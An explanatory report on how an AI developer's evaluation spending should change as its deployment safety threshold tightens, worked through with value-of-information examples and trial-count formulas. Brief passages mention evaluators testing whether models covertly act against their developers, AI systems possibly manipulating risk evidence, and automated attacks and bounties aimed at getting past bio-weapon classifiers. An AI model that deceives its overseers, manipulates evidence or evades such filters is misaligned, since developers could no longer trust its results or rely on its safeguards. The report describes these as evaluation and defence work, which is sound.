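# How evaluation spending should scale with the strictness of an AI developer's safety threshold

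## What makes a safety threshold strict, and what does evaluation spending buy?

Frontier AI developers are companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Before releasing a new model, they usually run evaluations, which are structured tests of whether the model could help someone cause serious harm or cause harm on its own. Many developers have also published safety thresholds, which are limits past which they will not release a model, or will release it only with extra protection. Testing takes money and time, so a developer with a threshold has to decide how much of both to spend on finding out whether a model exceeds it. It isn't obvious how that spending should change as the threshold gets stricter.

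The developer can deploy the model, hold it back, or add safeguards and then deploy it. OpenAI did two of these within a few weeks in 2026. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it explained that extra evaluations had led it to place its model Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

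Evaluations inform this choice at more than one point. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes using the results to decide both whether a model is safe to deploy and which guardrails it needs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard process, in which a developer that finds the risk unacceptable adds mitigations and reassesses until the risk is acceptable. One release can therefore take several rounds of testing.

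### Kinds of evaluation

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to draw out its abilities. For example, OpenAI tested Astra to learn whether, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Safety evaluations, which Shevlane and colleagues call alignment evaluations, measure what a model tends to do. In November 2026 OpenAI signed an agreement with Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

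Safeguard tests measure whether the protections around a model hold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It built an automated system to attack its biological-weapons classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. It then compared the system's findings with those of the bug bounties it ran between April and September 2026, which paid outsiders to find ways around the same filters.

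A developer often needs more than one of these, because the results depend on each other. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer's risk tolerance and its model's capabilities together determine the minimum level of safeguards it must reach. A worrying capability result thus makes the safeguard test harder to pass. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point less formally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them.

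### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Compute thresholds count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known cases: the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order set reporting duties at 10²⁶. These thresholds are practical because developers can estimate compute before training and outsiders may be able to verify it, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes. The same report advises against using compute alone, because it predicts risk poorly and more efficient algorithms keep making the threshold obsolete.

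A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Such a threshold can bind a developer more or less strictly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

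A risk threshold directly limits the probability of a given amount of harm. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing may occur at most once per billion flight-hours. For AI, Campos and colleagues give the example of a threshold that allows at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, assign a different role to each kind of threshold. Compute thresholds are a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, capability thresholds are the main trigger for extra safety measures, and risk thresholds are the "ideal, though immature" standard behind both. Risk thresholds are ideal because they concern the harm itself rather than a proxy. They also put different dangers in the same units, so a developer can hold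 cyberattacks and bioweapons to the same level of risk and divide its safety resources consistently. Capability thresholds set without that common measure may imply quite different levels of risk in different domains.

AI risk is hard to estimate. There have been few AI incidents to learn from, so estimates rest on modelling and expert judgement, which are unreliable for rare catastrophes. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about hostile groups and society's weak points. And a company that must stay under a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues found that capability thresholds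 were still best practice among frontier companies as of April 2026.

Few capability thresholds are numerical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's policy of the time at 25% on this criterion. Only the highest threshold for automated AI research had a quantitative definition, and Anthropic had not indicated how it would measure that threshold. Numerical thresholds also have problems. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed capability limits based on perplexity (how well a model predicts the continuation of a text) and other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

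The simplest form of risk threshold is the most useful for working out how much to spend on evaluation. The developer deploys a model only if the probability that it is unsafe is no higher than the safety threshold, *t*.

### Three ways to tighten a threshold

A stricter threshold permits deployment in fewer cases. Developers can make a threshold stricter by lowering the rate of harm they tolerate, requiring more confidence that a model is safe, or setting the trigger at a weaker capability. Each change affects testing differently.

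One way to make a threshold stricter is to lower the rate of harm it allows. For example, a developer might accept that one misuse attempt in 1,000 gets past its filters, then lower the limit to one in 10,000. The failures it has to rule out are then ten times rarer, so a test of a given size is less likely to contain one. Such limits vary widely in established industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

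A developer can also be stricter by demanding more confidence, for example by keeping the limit at one in 1,000 but requiring 99% rather than 95% certainty that the model is under it. Some recent tightening is of this kind. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and acknowledges that this slows its releases. Anthropic's policy calls for "very high evidentiary standards" once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, since those systems might have manipulated the evidence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin on top of the threshold, to cover uncertainties such as capability gains after the assessment and tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave the margin out.

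The threshold *t* sets how confident the developer must be that a model is safe. If "unsafe" means "fails more often than the limit", then lowering *t* from 5% to 1% requires the developer to be 99% rather than 95% sure that the model is safe. Lowering the limit instead changes which models count as unsafe.

A weaker trigger makes the developer act earlier. Anthropic's policy has two triggers for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the weaker one if it helps people with basic training in the way the policy describes, and the stronger one if it lets a well-resourced team develop a novel weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred or so world-leading specialists. Anthropic also says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds below the one for automated AI research. With a weaker trigger, testers look for the ability to do easier tasks. More models will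 have that ability, so even before testing begins, the probability of finding it is higher. But Koessler and colleagues warned that companies may set their triggers too low if they consider only whether a capability could lead to disaster, and not how likely that is.

### What the money buys

The simplest use of evaluation money is to run more trials, which reduces random error. A model's behaviour varies between runs, so a handful of runs can miss a problem. If a dangerous behaviour appears in one run out of 50, ten independent runs will miss it about 82% of the time.

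Repeated runs do little to fix a test that is too easy or that fails to draw out what the model can do. Harder tasks bring the test closer to the real danger, because success on classroom hacking exercises does not show whether a model can break into a well-defended network. Elicitation is the effort to make a model show its full capability through prompting, tools, computing power or further training. A tester who does too little of it may record a weakness that a determined user would soon overcome. Repeating the same weak test 1,000 times will not reveal this mistake, because every run shares it, and correcting it requires a better method.

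Human baselines and uplift studies provide the comparison that many thresholds assume. A baseline records how well people do at the same task, while an uplift study compares people who have the model with people who do not. Without such a comparison, it is hard to say whether a model "significantly helps" anyone. The result also depends on which baseline is used. For its novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so that the threshold does not gradually become harder to reach as older models improve everyone's starting point.

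Outside testers bring other methods and, ideally, independence, but they add considerable expense. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI uses six people for four months, or 24 person-months, and Apollo is one of four assessors. Testers' independence depends on the terms of their work. Ziosi and colleagues point to early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Apollo's terms are better on publication, since OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi still judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

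Evaluation also takes calendar time, which may well be its largest burden even though no one bills for it. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that standards or regulation could set a minimum duration for testing before deployment. The value of a few weeks to a developer is hard to estimate, but Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives some idea. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Most of that delay was for security and alignment work, so it indicates how valuable time is to a developer but not how much time evaluation takes.

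Safeguards draw on the same resources as evaluation, so money that a developer spends on measuring a model's dangers could instead go towards reducing them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

### A running example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and, before testing it, estimates a 5% probability that it is unsafe (the prior, *q*). Deploying a safe model brings a benefit *B* of $100 million. Deploying an unsafe one causes a harm *C*, which varies from $200 million upwards. The loss ratio *L* is *C* divided by *B*. Holding the model back brings neither benefit nor harm. These figures are invented, and the example leaves out safeguards for now.

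A developer who weighs both outcomes compares the expected result of deploying with zero:

(1 − *q*)*B* − *qC* ≥ 0

Moving the terms in *q* to one side gives *B* ≥ *q*(*B* + *C*), so the developer deploys when

*q* ≤ *t*, where *t* = *B*/(*B* + *C*) = 1/(1 + *L*).

The stakes then determine the threshold. When *C* is $1.9 billion, *t* is 100/2,000, or 5%, which equals the prior.

| Harm *C* | Loss ratio *L* | Threshold *t* | Choice without testing, at *q* = 5% |
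|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 2 | 33.3% | Deploy |
| $1.9 billion | 19 | 5% | Break-even |
| $9.9 billion | 99 | 1% | Hold back |
| $99.9 billion | 999 | 0.1% | Hold back |

The last row is plausible. Shevlane and colleagues count damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars as one mark of an extreme risk.

Koessler and colleagues observe that greater benefits can justify a less strict threshold, and the formula is consistent with this. With *C* at $1.9 billion, doubling *B* to $200 million raises *t* to about 9.5%. Anthropic has committed to a looser version of the same weighing, in which its regular risk reports explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. In practice, both *B* and *C* are open to dispute. Company revenue leaves out many benefits to society, such as scientific advances, and a developer that counts only its own losses will choose a smaller *C*, and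 therefore a less strict threshold, than the public would. A regulator might therefore impose a *t* that is not based on the developer's own *B* and *C*.

In the example, testing moves the developer's probability away from 5%. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after the test result rather than before it, not counting the cost of the test.

On the simple view, a developer should spend more on evaluation every time it tightens its safety threshold, because mistakes are worse when *t* is lower and the developer needs stronger evidence that the model is safe.

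## Does a stricter threshold make an evaluation more valuable?

An evaluation helps a developer only if its result can change what the developer does. If every possible result would lead to the same choice, the developer could skip the evaluation and do just as well. Tightening the threshold changes which results can alter the choice, so it can make an evaluation more valuable, less valuable or worthless.

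### What a test result is worth

The value of information is a concept from decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026), in *The Last Expectation*, trace it to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and by the engineer Ronald Howard in 1966. In his paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), Howard imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain quantity before someone has to decide. The offer is worth the expected profit with the clairvoyant's help minus the expected profit without it. That is the most any real experiment about the quantity could be worth.

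In Howard's example, a company is bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Without more information, the company's best bid is 5/4, which earns it 9/32 on average. Knowing its exact cost would let it adjust its bid, but would raise its average profit by only 1/96. Knowing the lowest rival bid would raise its average profit by 27/96, because the company could then bid just below its rival, or not bid when the contract wasn't worth winning.

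The value of information therefore depends on more than how much uncertainty a test removes. Howard contrasted it with Shannon's information theory, which measures information by probabilities alone. On Shannon's measure, news of losing everything on the stock market carries as much information as news of eating whale steak for supper, if the two events are equally likely.

Friedli and colleagues write the value of information as an average over the possible results, weighted by how likely each result is. Each result contributes the expected cost of the choice the decision-maker would have made without the information, minus the expected cost of the best choice, with both costs calculated given that result. A result that leaves the best choice unchanged adds zero. When the results that would change the choice are rare, the value is hard to estimate by simulation, because most simulated results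 add nothing.

A company's own rules can also remove the value of a test. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for businesses to choose which AI pilots to fund. In one invented case, a system issues customer refunds after a person approves each one. The system can't pass the risk check at the scale the company wants, and evidence from its pilot doesn't carry over to that scale. Srivastava recommends redesigning the project before reconsidering the pilot. A calculated information value doesn't justify a pilot if the risk rule would block expansion whatever the pilot found.

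The answer depends on which decision the evaluation informs, though. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through the case of a robotics company that is deciding not whether to deploy but, at an earlier stage, whether to keep investing in safety controls and evidence. A result too weak to justify release might still justify more safety work, which would give it some value. The running example leaves out such decisions.

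### A perfect test

In the running example, *q* is 5% and *B* is $100 million. Without a test, the developer's expected gain is (1 − *q*)*B* − *qC* if it deploys the model and zero if it doesn't. With a perfect test, it would deploy the model only if it was safe, for an expected gain of (1 − *q*)*B*, or $95 million.

How much of this the developer owes to the test depends on what it would have done otherwise. If it would have deployed, the test saves it the expected harm, *qC*. If it would have held back, the test gains it the expected benefit, (1 − *q*)*B*. Since the developer deploys by default only when the expected harm is the smaller of these amounts, the value of perfect information is

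min(*qC*, (1 − *q*)*B*).

When the harm *C* is $200 million, a perfect test is worth $10 million. Its value rises with *C* until *C* reaches $1.9 billion, where the threshold equals the 5% prior and the test is worth $95 million. Beyond that point, its value stays at $95 million however strict the threshold becomes. Without a test, the developer would hold the model back and no longer risk the harm, so a test can only recover the benefit of releasing a safe model.

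### An imperfect test

Real evaluations miss some unsafe models and flag some safe ones. Let the sensitivity, *s*, be the probability that an evaluation flags an unsafe model, and let the false-alarm rate, *f*, be the probability that it flags a safe one. Both probabilities are for the whole evaluation, not a single trial. Suppose *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.1.

If the developer deploys after a pass and holds back after a flag, it deploys a safe model with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) and an unsafe one with probability *q*(1 − *s*). Its expected outcome is

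(1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *q*(1 − *s*)*C*.

When the developer would otherwise hold back and get nothing, this is also the value of the test. When it would otherwise deploy, we have to subtract what it would have gained by deploying without a test, (1 − *q*)*B* − *qC*, which leaves

*qsC* − (1 − *q*)*fB*.

This is the harm the test prevents minus the benefit it loses through false alarms. If either expression is negative, the developer does better to ignore the result, so the test's value is zero.

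When the harm *C* is $200 million, the test prevents $9 million of expected harm but its false alarms cost $9.5 million, so the developer should deploy whatever the result. The test starts to have value when *C* is about $211 million (a loss ratio of about 2.1 and a threshold of about 32%). As the threshold gets stricter, the test's value rises to a peak of $76 million, where the threshold equals the prior. It falls to $36 million at a threshold of 1% and to zero when *C* is $17.1 billion (a loss ratio of 171 and a threshold of about 0.6%).

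The value falls because, once *t* is below the prior, the developer holds the model back by default, and only a pass can change that decision. But one in ten unsafe models also passes. The more harm such a model would do, the less the developer gains by deploying after a pass, until deploying is no better than holding every model back.

The table compares this test with a more sensitive one and a perfect one. The benefit is $100 million throughout, and both imperfect tests have a false-alarm rate of 10%.

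| Harm *C* | Threshold *t* | Value at *s* = 0.9 | Value at *s* = 0.99 | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 33.3% | 0 | $0.4 million | $10 million |
| $500 million | 16.7% | $13 million | $15 million | $25 million |
| $1.9 billion | 5% | $76 million | $85 million | $95 million |
| $4.9 billion | 2% | $61 million | $83 million | $95 million |
| $9.9 billion | 1% | $36 million | $81 million | $95 million |
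| $17.1 billion | 0.58% | 0 | $77 million | $95 million |
| $99.9 billion | 0.1% | 0 | $36 million | $95 million |

Bayes' rule gives a quicker way to find the thresholds at which a test is useful. Before testing, the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 19. A flag is nine times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, so it raises the odds to 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. A pass is nine times as likely from a safe model, so it lowers the odds to 1 to 171, or 0.58%. The test can change the decision only if the threshold lies between 0.58% and 32%. With a looser threshold the developer deploys even after a flag, and with a stricter one it doesn't deploy even after a pass.

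The height of the peak depends on the gap between the two rates, *s* − *f*. When *t* equals the prior, both expressions reduce to (1 − *q*)(*s* − *f*)*B*, so a test that flags safe and unsafe models equally often is worthless, however many unsafe models it catches. *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) found the same in a model of cyber defence, where a sensor that raises the alarm equally often for hacked and intact computers doesn't reduce the defender's costs.

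### Better tests gain what the old test loses

A developer that tightens its threshold can also change its test. In both expressions above, the marginal value of sensitivity *s* is *qC*, which keeps growing as the harm grows, as long as the test can change the decision. One more percentage point of sensitivity is worth about $1 million at a 5% threshold and about $5 million at a 1% threshold.

Cutting false alarms by one percentage point is worth (1 − *q*)*B*/100, or about $1 million, at either threshold. Raising sensitivity by one point is worth the same amount when *t* equals the prior, but at a 1% threshold the developer should be willing to accept about five more points of false alarms for one more point of sensitivity. The developer should therefore set its evaluation to flag models more readily as the threshold tightens, if it can adjust this.

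Raising a test's sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.99, perhaps through better elicitation, is worth about $9 million at a 5% threshold and $45 million at 1%. The upgrade is worth most, about $77 million, at the threshold where the old test becomes useless. At stricter thresholds the upgrade loses value, because the new test also misses some unsafe models, and at about 0.06% the new test becomes useless too. Any test that misses some unsafe models, even a good one, loses value once *t* is below the prior, but a more sensitive test loses it more slowly, so its advantage grows for a while as the threshold tightens.

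A developer can also recover some of the lost value by recording more detail than pass or fail. Suppose the original test has three possible results. An unsafe model gets a clean result 2% of the time, an unclear one 8% and an alarming one 90%. A safe model gets these results 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If the developer counts an unclear result as a pass, this is the same test as before, with *s* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.1.

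But the probability that the model is unsafe is about 0.2% after a clean result, compared with 1.4% after an unclear one. With a 1% threshold, the developer should deploy only after a clean result, which makes the test worth $47 million instead of $36 million. If the harm is $17.1 billion, the pass-or-fail version is worthless, but the three-way version is still worth about $40 million.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) makes a more general argument of this kind. Gans compares training a prediction system to give accurate probabilities with building the user's costs into its training. In a simple two-way decision, the best cutoff is the cost of a false positive divided by the combined costs of a false positive and a false negative, which has the same form as *B*/(*B* + *C*). If training gives two different cases nearly the same score, no later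 cutoff can separate them. Accurate probabilities remain useful when the costs change, as they do when a developer revises its threshold. This argument assumes that people apply the right cutoff, and Gans finds that building the costs in can be better when people find detailed probabilities hard to use.

### Why the developer tightened its threshold

So far *t* has fallen because the harm has grown. It also falls when the benefit shrinks, for example because a competitor has released a similar model. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*, so either change can bring it to 1%, but the test's dollar value is quite different in the two cases.

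The next table starts from the same values, *B* = $100 million and *C* = $1.9 billion, and changes one at a time. In the rows with a threshold above 5%, the harm is smaller or the benefit is larger than at the start.

| Threshold *t* | Test (*s* = 0.9), only *C* changes | Test (*s* = 0.9), only *B* changes | Perfect test, only *C* changes | Perfect test, only *B* changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | $13 million | $49 million | $25 million | $95 million |
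| 5% | $76 million | $76 million | $95 million | $95 million |
| 2% | $61 million | $24 million | $95 million | $37 million |
| 1% | $36 million | $7 million | $95 million | $18 million |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | $95 million | $2 million |

In both cases, the test is useful over the same range of thresholds, and its value peaks where *t* equals the prior. But below 5%, the value falls much faster when the benefit is shrinking, because passing the test recovers less benefit. Two developers with the same model, test and 1% threshold could reasonably value that test at $36 million and $7 million. Even a perfect test loses nearly all its value if the threshold is strict only because the model isn't worth much.

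This makes it hard to infer a sensible evaluation budget from a published threshold. An outsider would also need to know roughly what the developer expects to gain from the model.

Making the trigger weaker also raises the prior, which changes the value of the test. With the threshold still at 5%, *B* at $100 million and *C* at $1.9 billion, raising the prior from 1% to 5% increases the test's value from $7 million to $76 million. At a prior of 20%, the value drops to $34 million, because the developer is already fairly sure it should hold the model back. (In practice *C* would probably fall too, since weaker capabilities tend to do less damage.) The test is again worth most when the prior equals the threshold.

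### How general is the pattern?

In the example, the value of the evaluation peaks when *t* equals the prior, which is exactly when the developer is indifferent between the options beforehand. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* shows that, under quite general conditions, information is worth most to someone who is indifferent beforehand, and is worth less the more strongly they prefer one option. The result holds whatever the decision-maker's wealth or attitude to risk, but it measures value in utility, which may not rise and fall with value in dollars.

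This helps explain why no simple rule connects the stakes of a decision to the value of information. In *The Determinants of Information Value*, Hilton (1981) brought together the general results and found that some properties of an information source affect its value in a consistent direction, while properties of the decision and the decision-maker do not. Raising a test's sensitivity, which is a property of the source, never makes the test less valuable if the false-alarm rate stays fixed. But increasing the harm, the benefit or the prior, which are properties of the decision, can raise or lower the test's value.

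Gans explains why better information never hurts. The expected payoff from the best available choice is a convex function of the probability that the model is unsafe, meaning its slope never decreases. In the example, the graph slopes down to zero at *t* and is flat from there. A more informative test spreads the developer's possible estimates of that probability further apart without changing their average. Because the payoff is convex, this can only raise the expected payoff or leave it the same. The argument leaves out the cost of the test and assumes that the developer interprets the result correctly.

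Attitudes to risk don't have a consistent effect either. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that Hilton found no general relation between the value of information and risk aversion, and that LaValle had found none with wealth in 1968. In the running example, a developer that dreads a catastrophe more than its dollar cost suggests is in effect using a larger *C*. That makes an imperfect test more valuable while *t* is above the prior and less valuable once *t* falls below it. A cautious developer may therefore have less use for a given test than a relaxed one, because it has already decided not to deploy.

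### When a little testing is worth nothing

A strict threshold also makes small amounts of testing less useful. Radner and Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2001) explain in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* that if information is worth nothing at first but something eventually, its value must rise at an increasing rate over some range. They add that people will therefore not buy small quantities of information, and that a small change in its price can move them from buying none to buying a lot.

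The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible states of the world and test results, and that the probabilities of those results change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero. It also assumes that, as the information approaches zero, the best choice after each result converges to the same choice. In the example, a very weak test moves the developer's 5% estimate only slightly, perhaps to 4.9% or 5.1%. If the threshold is 1%, the developer holds the model back in either case.

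With a false-alarm rate of 10% and a threshold of 1%, the test is worthless until its sensitivity exceeds about 83%. Above that, each extra percentage point of sensitivity is worth about $5 million. At a threshold of 0.1%, the minimum sensitivity rises to about 98%. A developer with such a strict threshold may waste its money on a moderately good evaluation, even though a much more expensive one would be a good purchase.

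Chade and Schlee also show that the theorem can fail, for example when two options are equally good beforehand, so that even a small shift in probability can change the choice. This happens when *t* equals the prior. In the example, any sensitivity above the 10% false-alarm rate then gives the test some value.

Another exception is a result that is conclusive on its own, however rarely it occurs. Chade and Schlee's example has a signal that appears in only one state of the world, so seeing it once removes all doubt. A confirmed demonstration of a dangerous capability is similar. Suppose a quick check never raises a false alarm but catches only 1% of unsafe models. If the harm is $500 million and the developer plans to deploy, the check is worth $250,000, which may well be more than it costs. If the threshold is 1% and the developer plans to hold the model back, the same check is worth nothing,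 because passing it barely lowers the probability that the model is unsafe. A check without false alarms would need a sensitivity of about 81% to justify deployment at that threshold.

A few cheap checks can therefore make sense for a developer that expects to deploy. Once the threshold is stricter than the prior, testing is useful for this decision only if there is enough of it to make a pass convincing.

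How widely the theorem applies depends partly on how one measures the quantity of information. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition for zero initial value that depends only on the information source, not on the decision-maker's preferences. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that under one natural measure the value of information has no such flat start, and each extra unit is worth no more than the one before.

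A developer usually pays for trials or hours of work, so those are the units that matter for its budget. Chade and Schlee found that measuring information by the number of independent observations doesn't reliably avoid the problem, and they give an example in which each further observation is worth more than the last. They also cite Moscarini and Smith's result that the marginal value of observations eventually falls. A developer deciding how many trials to run therefore can't rule out a larger number just because the first few wouldn't be worth their cost.

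### What the AI evaluation literature adds

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies parts of this reasoning to AI developers. It recommends weighing what an evaluation would reveal against the burden it imposes. If the burden is clearly disproportionate, a less effective but less burdensome evaluation may be more appropriate. The comparison should account for the latest estimate of the harm's likelihood and severity, the developer's confidence in that estimate, and the developer's size and capacity.

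The paper treats this as a matter of judgement and gives no formula. In the running example, likelihood and severity would not be enough, and one also has to ask what the developer would do without the evaluation. Increasing the harm fivefold from $1.9 billion halves the value of the original test, so a greater risk may be a reason to drop an evaluation and buy a better one.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, comes closest to a quantitative treatment. Red-team evaluations are tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Kaur measures, in bits, how far a single result can shift the odds between acceptable and elevated risk. One bit doubles or halves the odds. The strength of a result depends on how differently the test behaves with safe and unsafe models. In one of Kaur's examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe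 models and 10% of safe ones, the same rates as the test in the running example. If it finds nothing, the result is worth 3.17 bits. Matching that with a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 prompts if the riskier model gave a harmful answer to one in 1,000 and the safer model to half as many. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model provides no evidence, so Kaur argues that a high attack success rate doesn't make a test informative.

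Kaur's measure reflects the strength of evidence rather than its value, and Howard's objection to Shannon applies to it. A pass on the running example's test carries 3.17 bits at every threshold, but the test is worth $76 million at a 5% threshold, $36 million at 1% and nothing at 0.1%. The measure does show how far short the test falls at 0.1%. To lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 5% to 0.1%, a pass would have to be about 53 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, and on this test it is nine times as likely.

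## How much more testing does a stricter threshold require?

When a test is too weak for a strict threshold, as the running example's is at 0.1%, the developer can run more trials. The number of extra trials depends on what the developer has made stricter. A developer that tolerates a tenth of the previous rate of harm needs about ten times as many trials. If it keeps the same rate but the loss ratio rises tenfold, it needs only a fixed number of extra trials. Moving the trigger to a weaker capability can even make testing cheaper.

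### Tolerating a lower rate of harm

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model gives a dangerous answer to fewer than one misuse attempt in 1,000. It runs *n* independent trials and gets a clean result, meaning no dangerous answers. If the true rate were *m*, the chance of a clean result would be (1 − *m*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the developer can rule out every rate for which that chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − *m*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

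*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*).

When *m* is small, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so

*n* ≈ 3/*m*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Conversely, *n* clean trials put an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the rate. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean result on it bounds the rate at 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which gives a bound of one in 701.

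Because *m* is in the denominator, a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean trials, and one in 10,000 takes 29,956. The numbers soon become impractical. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive its car for at least that distance to be reasonably confident that the car is good enough. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate that a limit of one failure in a billion runs requires about 3 billion runs without a failure.

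A model whose failure rate is below the limit may still fail during the test. If the limit is one in 1,000 and the model's true rate is one in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. At a true rate of one in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A model therefore has to be well below the limit before a test of this size is likely to show that it is under it. If the developer sees one failure, it needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim.

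### Demanding more confidence at the same rate

Raising the confidence level requires far fewer extra trials than tightening the threshold. The 3 in the rule of three, which gives 95% confidence, becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%. The developer can therefore cut the chance of clearing a bad model from 5% to 0.1%, a factor of 50, with little more than twice the trials.

This kind of confidence is the chance that a model at the limit would have failed at least once during the test, not the probability that the tested model is safe. To apply the threshold *t*, the developer also has to account for the prior, and Kaur derives a sample-size criterion that does so.

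Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model is unsafe, producing harm at rate *p* per trial, with the hypothesis that it is safe, producing harm at a lower rate, *rp*. The developer is trying to rule out the rate *p*, which may be quite different from the model's actual rate. The improvement ratio *r* lies between 0 and 1. Kaur mostly sets it at 0.5 because safety reports most commonly claim a 50% reduction.

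A clean result has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the model is unsafe and (1 − *rp*)ⁿ if it is safe. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe. The developer should deploy when those odds are at most 1/*L*, which is the same rule as a probability of at most *t*. The factor therefore has to be no larger than

τ = 1/(*L* × prior odds).

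Solving for the number of trials gives

*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)] ≈ −ln τ / (*p*(1 − *r*)).

The loss ratio *L* appears only inside the logarithm, so raising it tenfold adds about 2.3/(*p*(1 − *r*)) trials, whatever its starting value. Lowering *p* tenfold multiplies the total number of trials by ten.

When *r* is 0.5 and *p* is 1%, Kaur finds that a developer needs 458 clean trials to cut the odds tenfold and 915 to cut them a hundredfold. A thousandfold cut would take about 1,370, since each factor of ten adds the same number of trials. But the hundredfold cut takes 9,204 trials when *p* is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

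The next table shows the minimum number of clean trials that the criterion requires in the running example, with the 5% prior and *r* at 0.5.

| Threshold *t* | Loss ratio *L* | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 99 | 328 | 3,299 | 33,012 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 787 | 7,919 | 79,241 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 1,244 | 12,523 | 125,307 |

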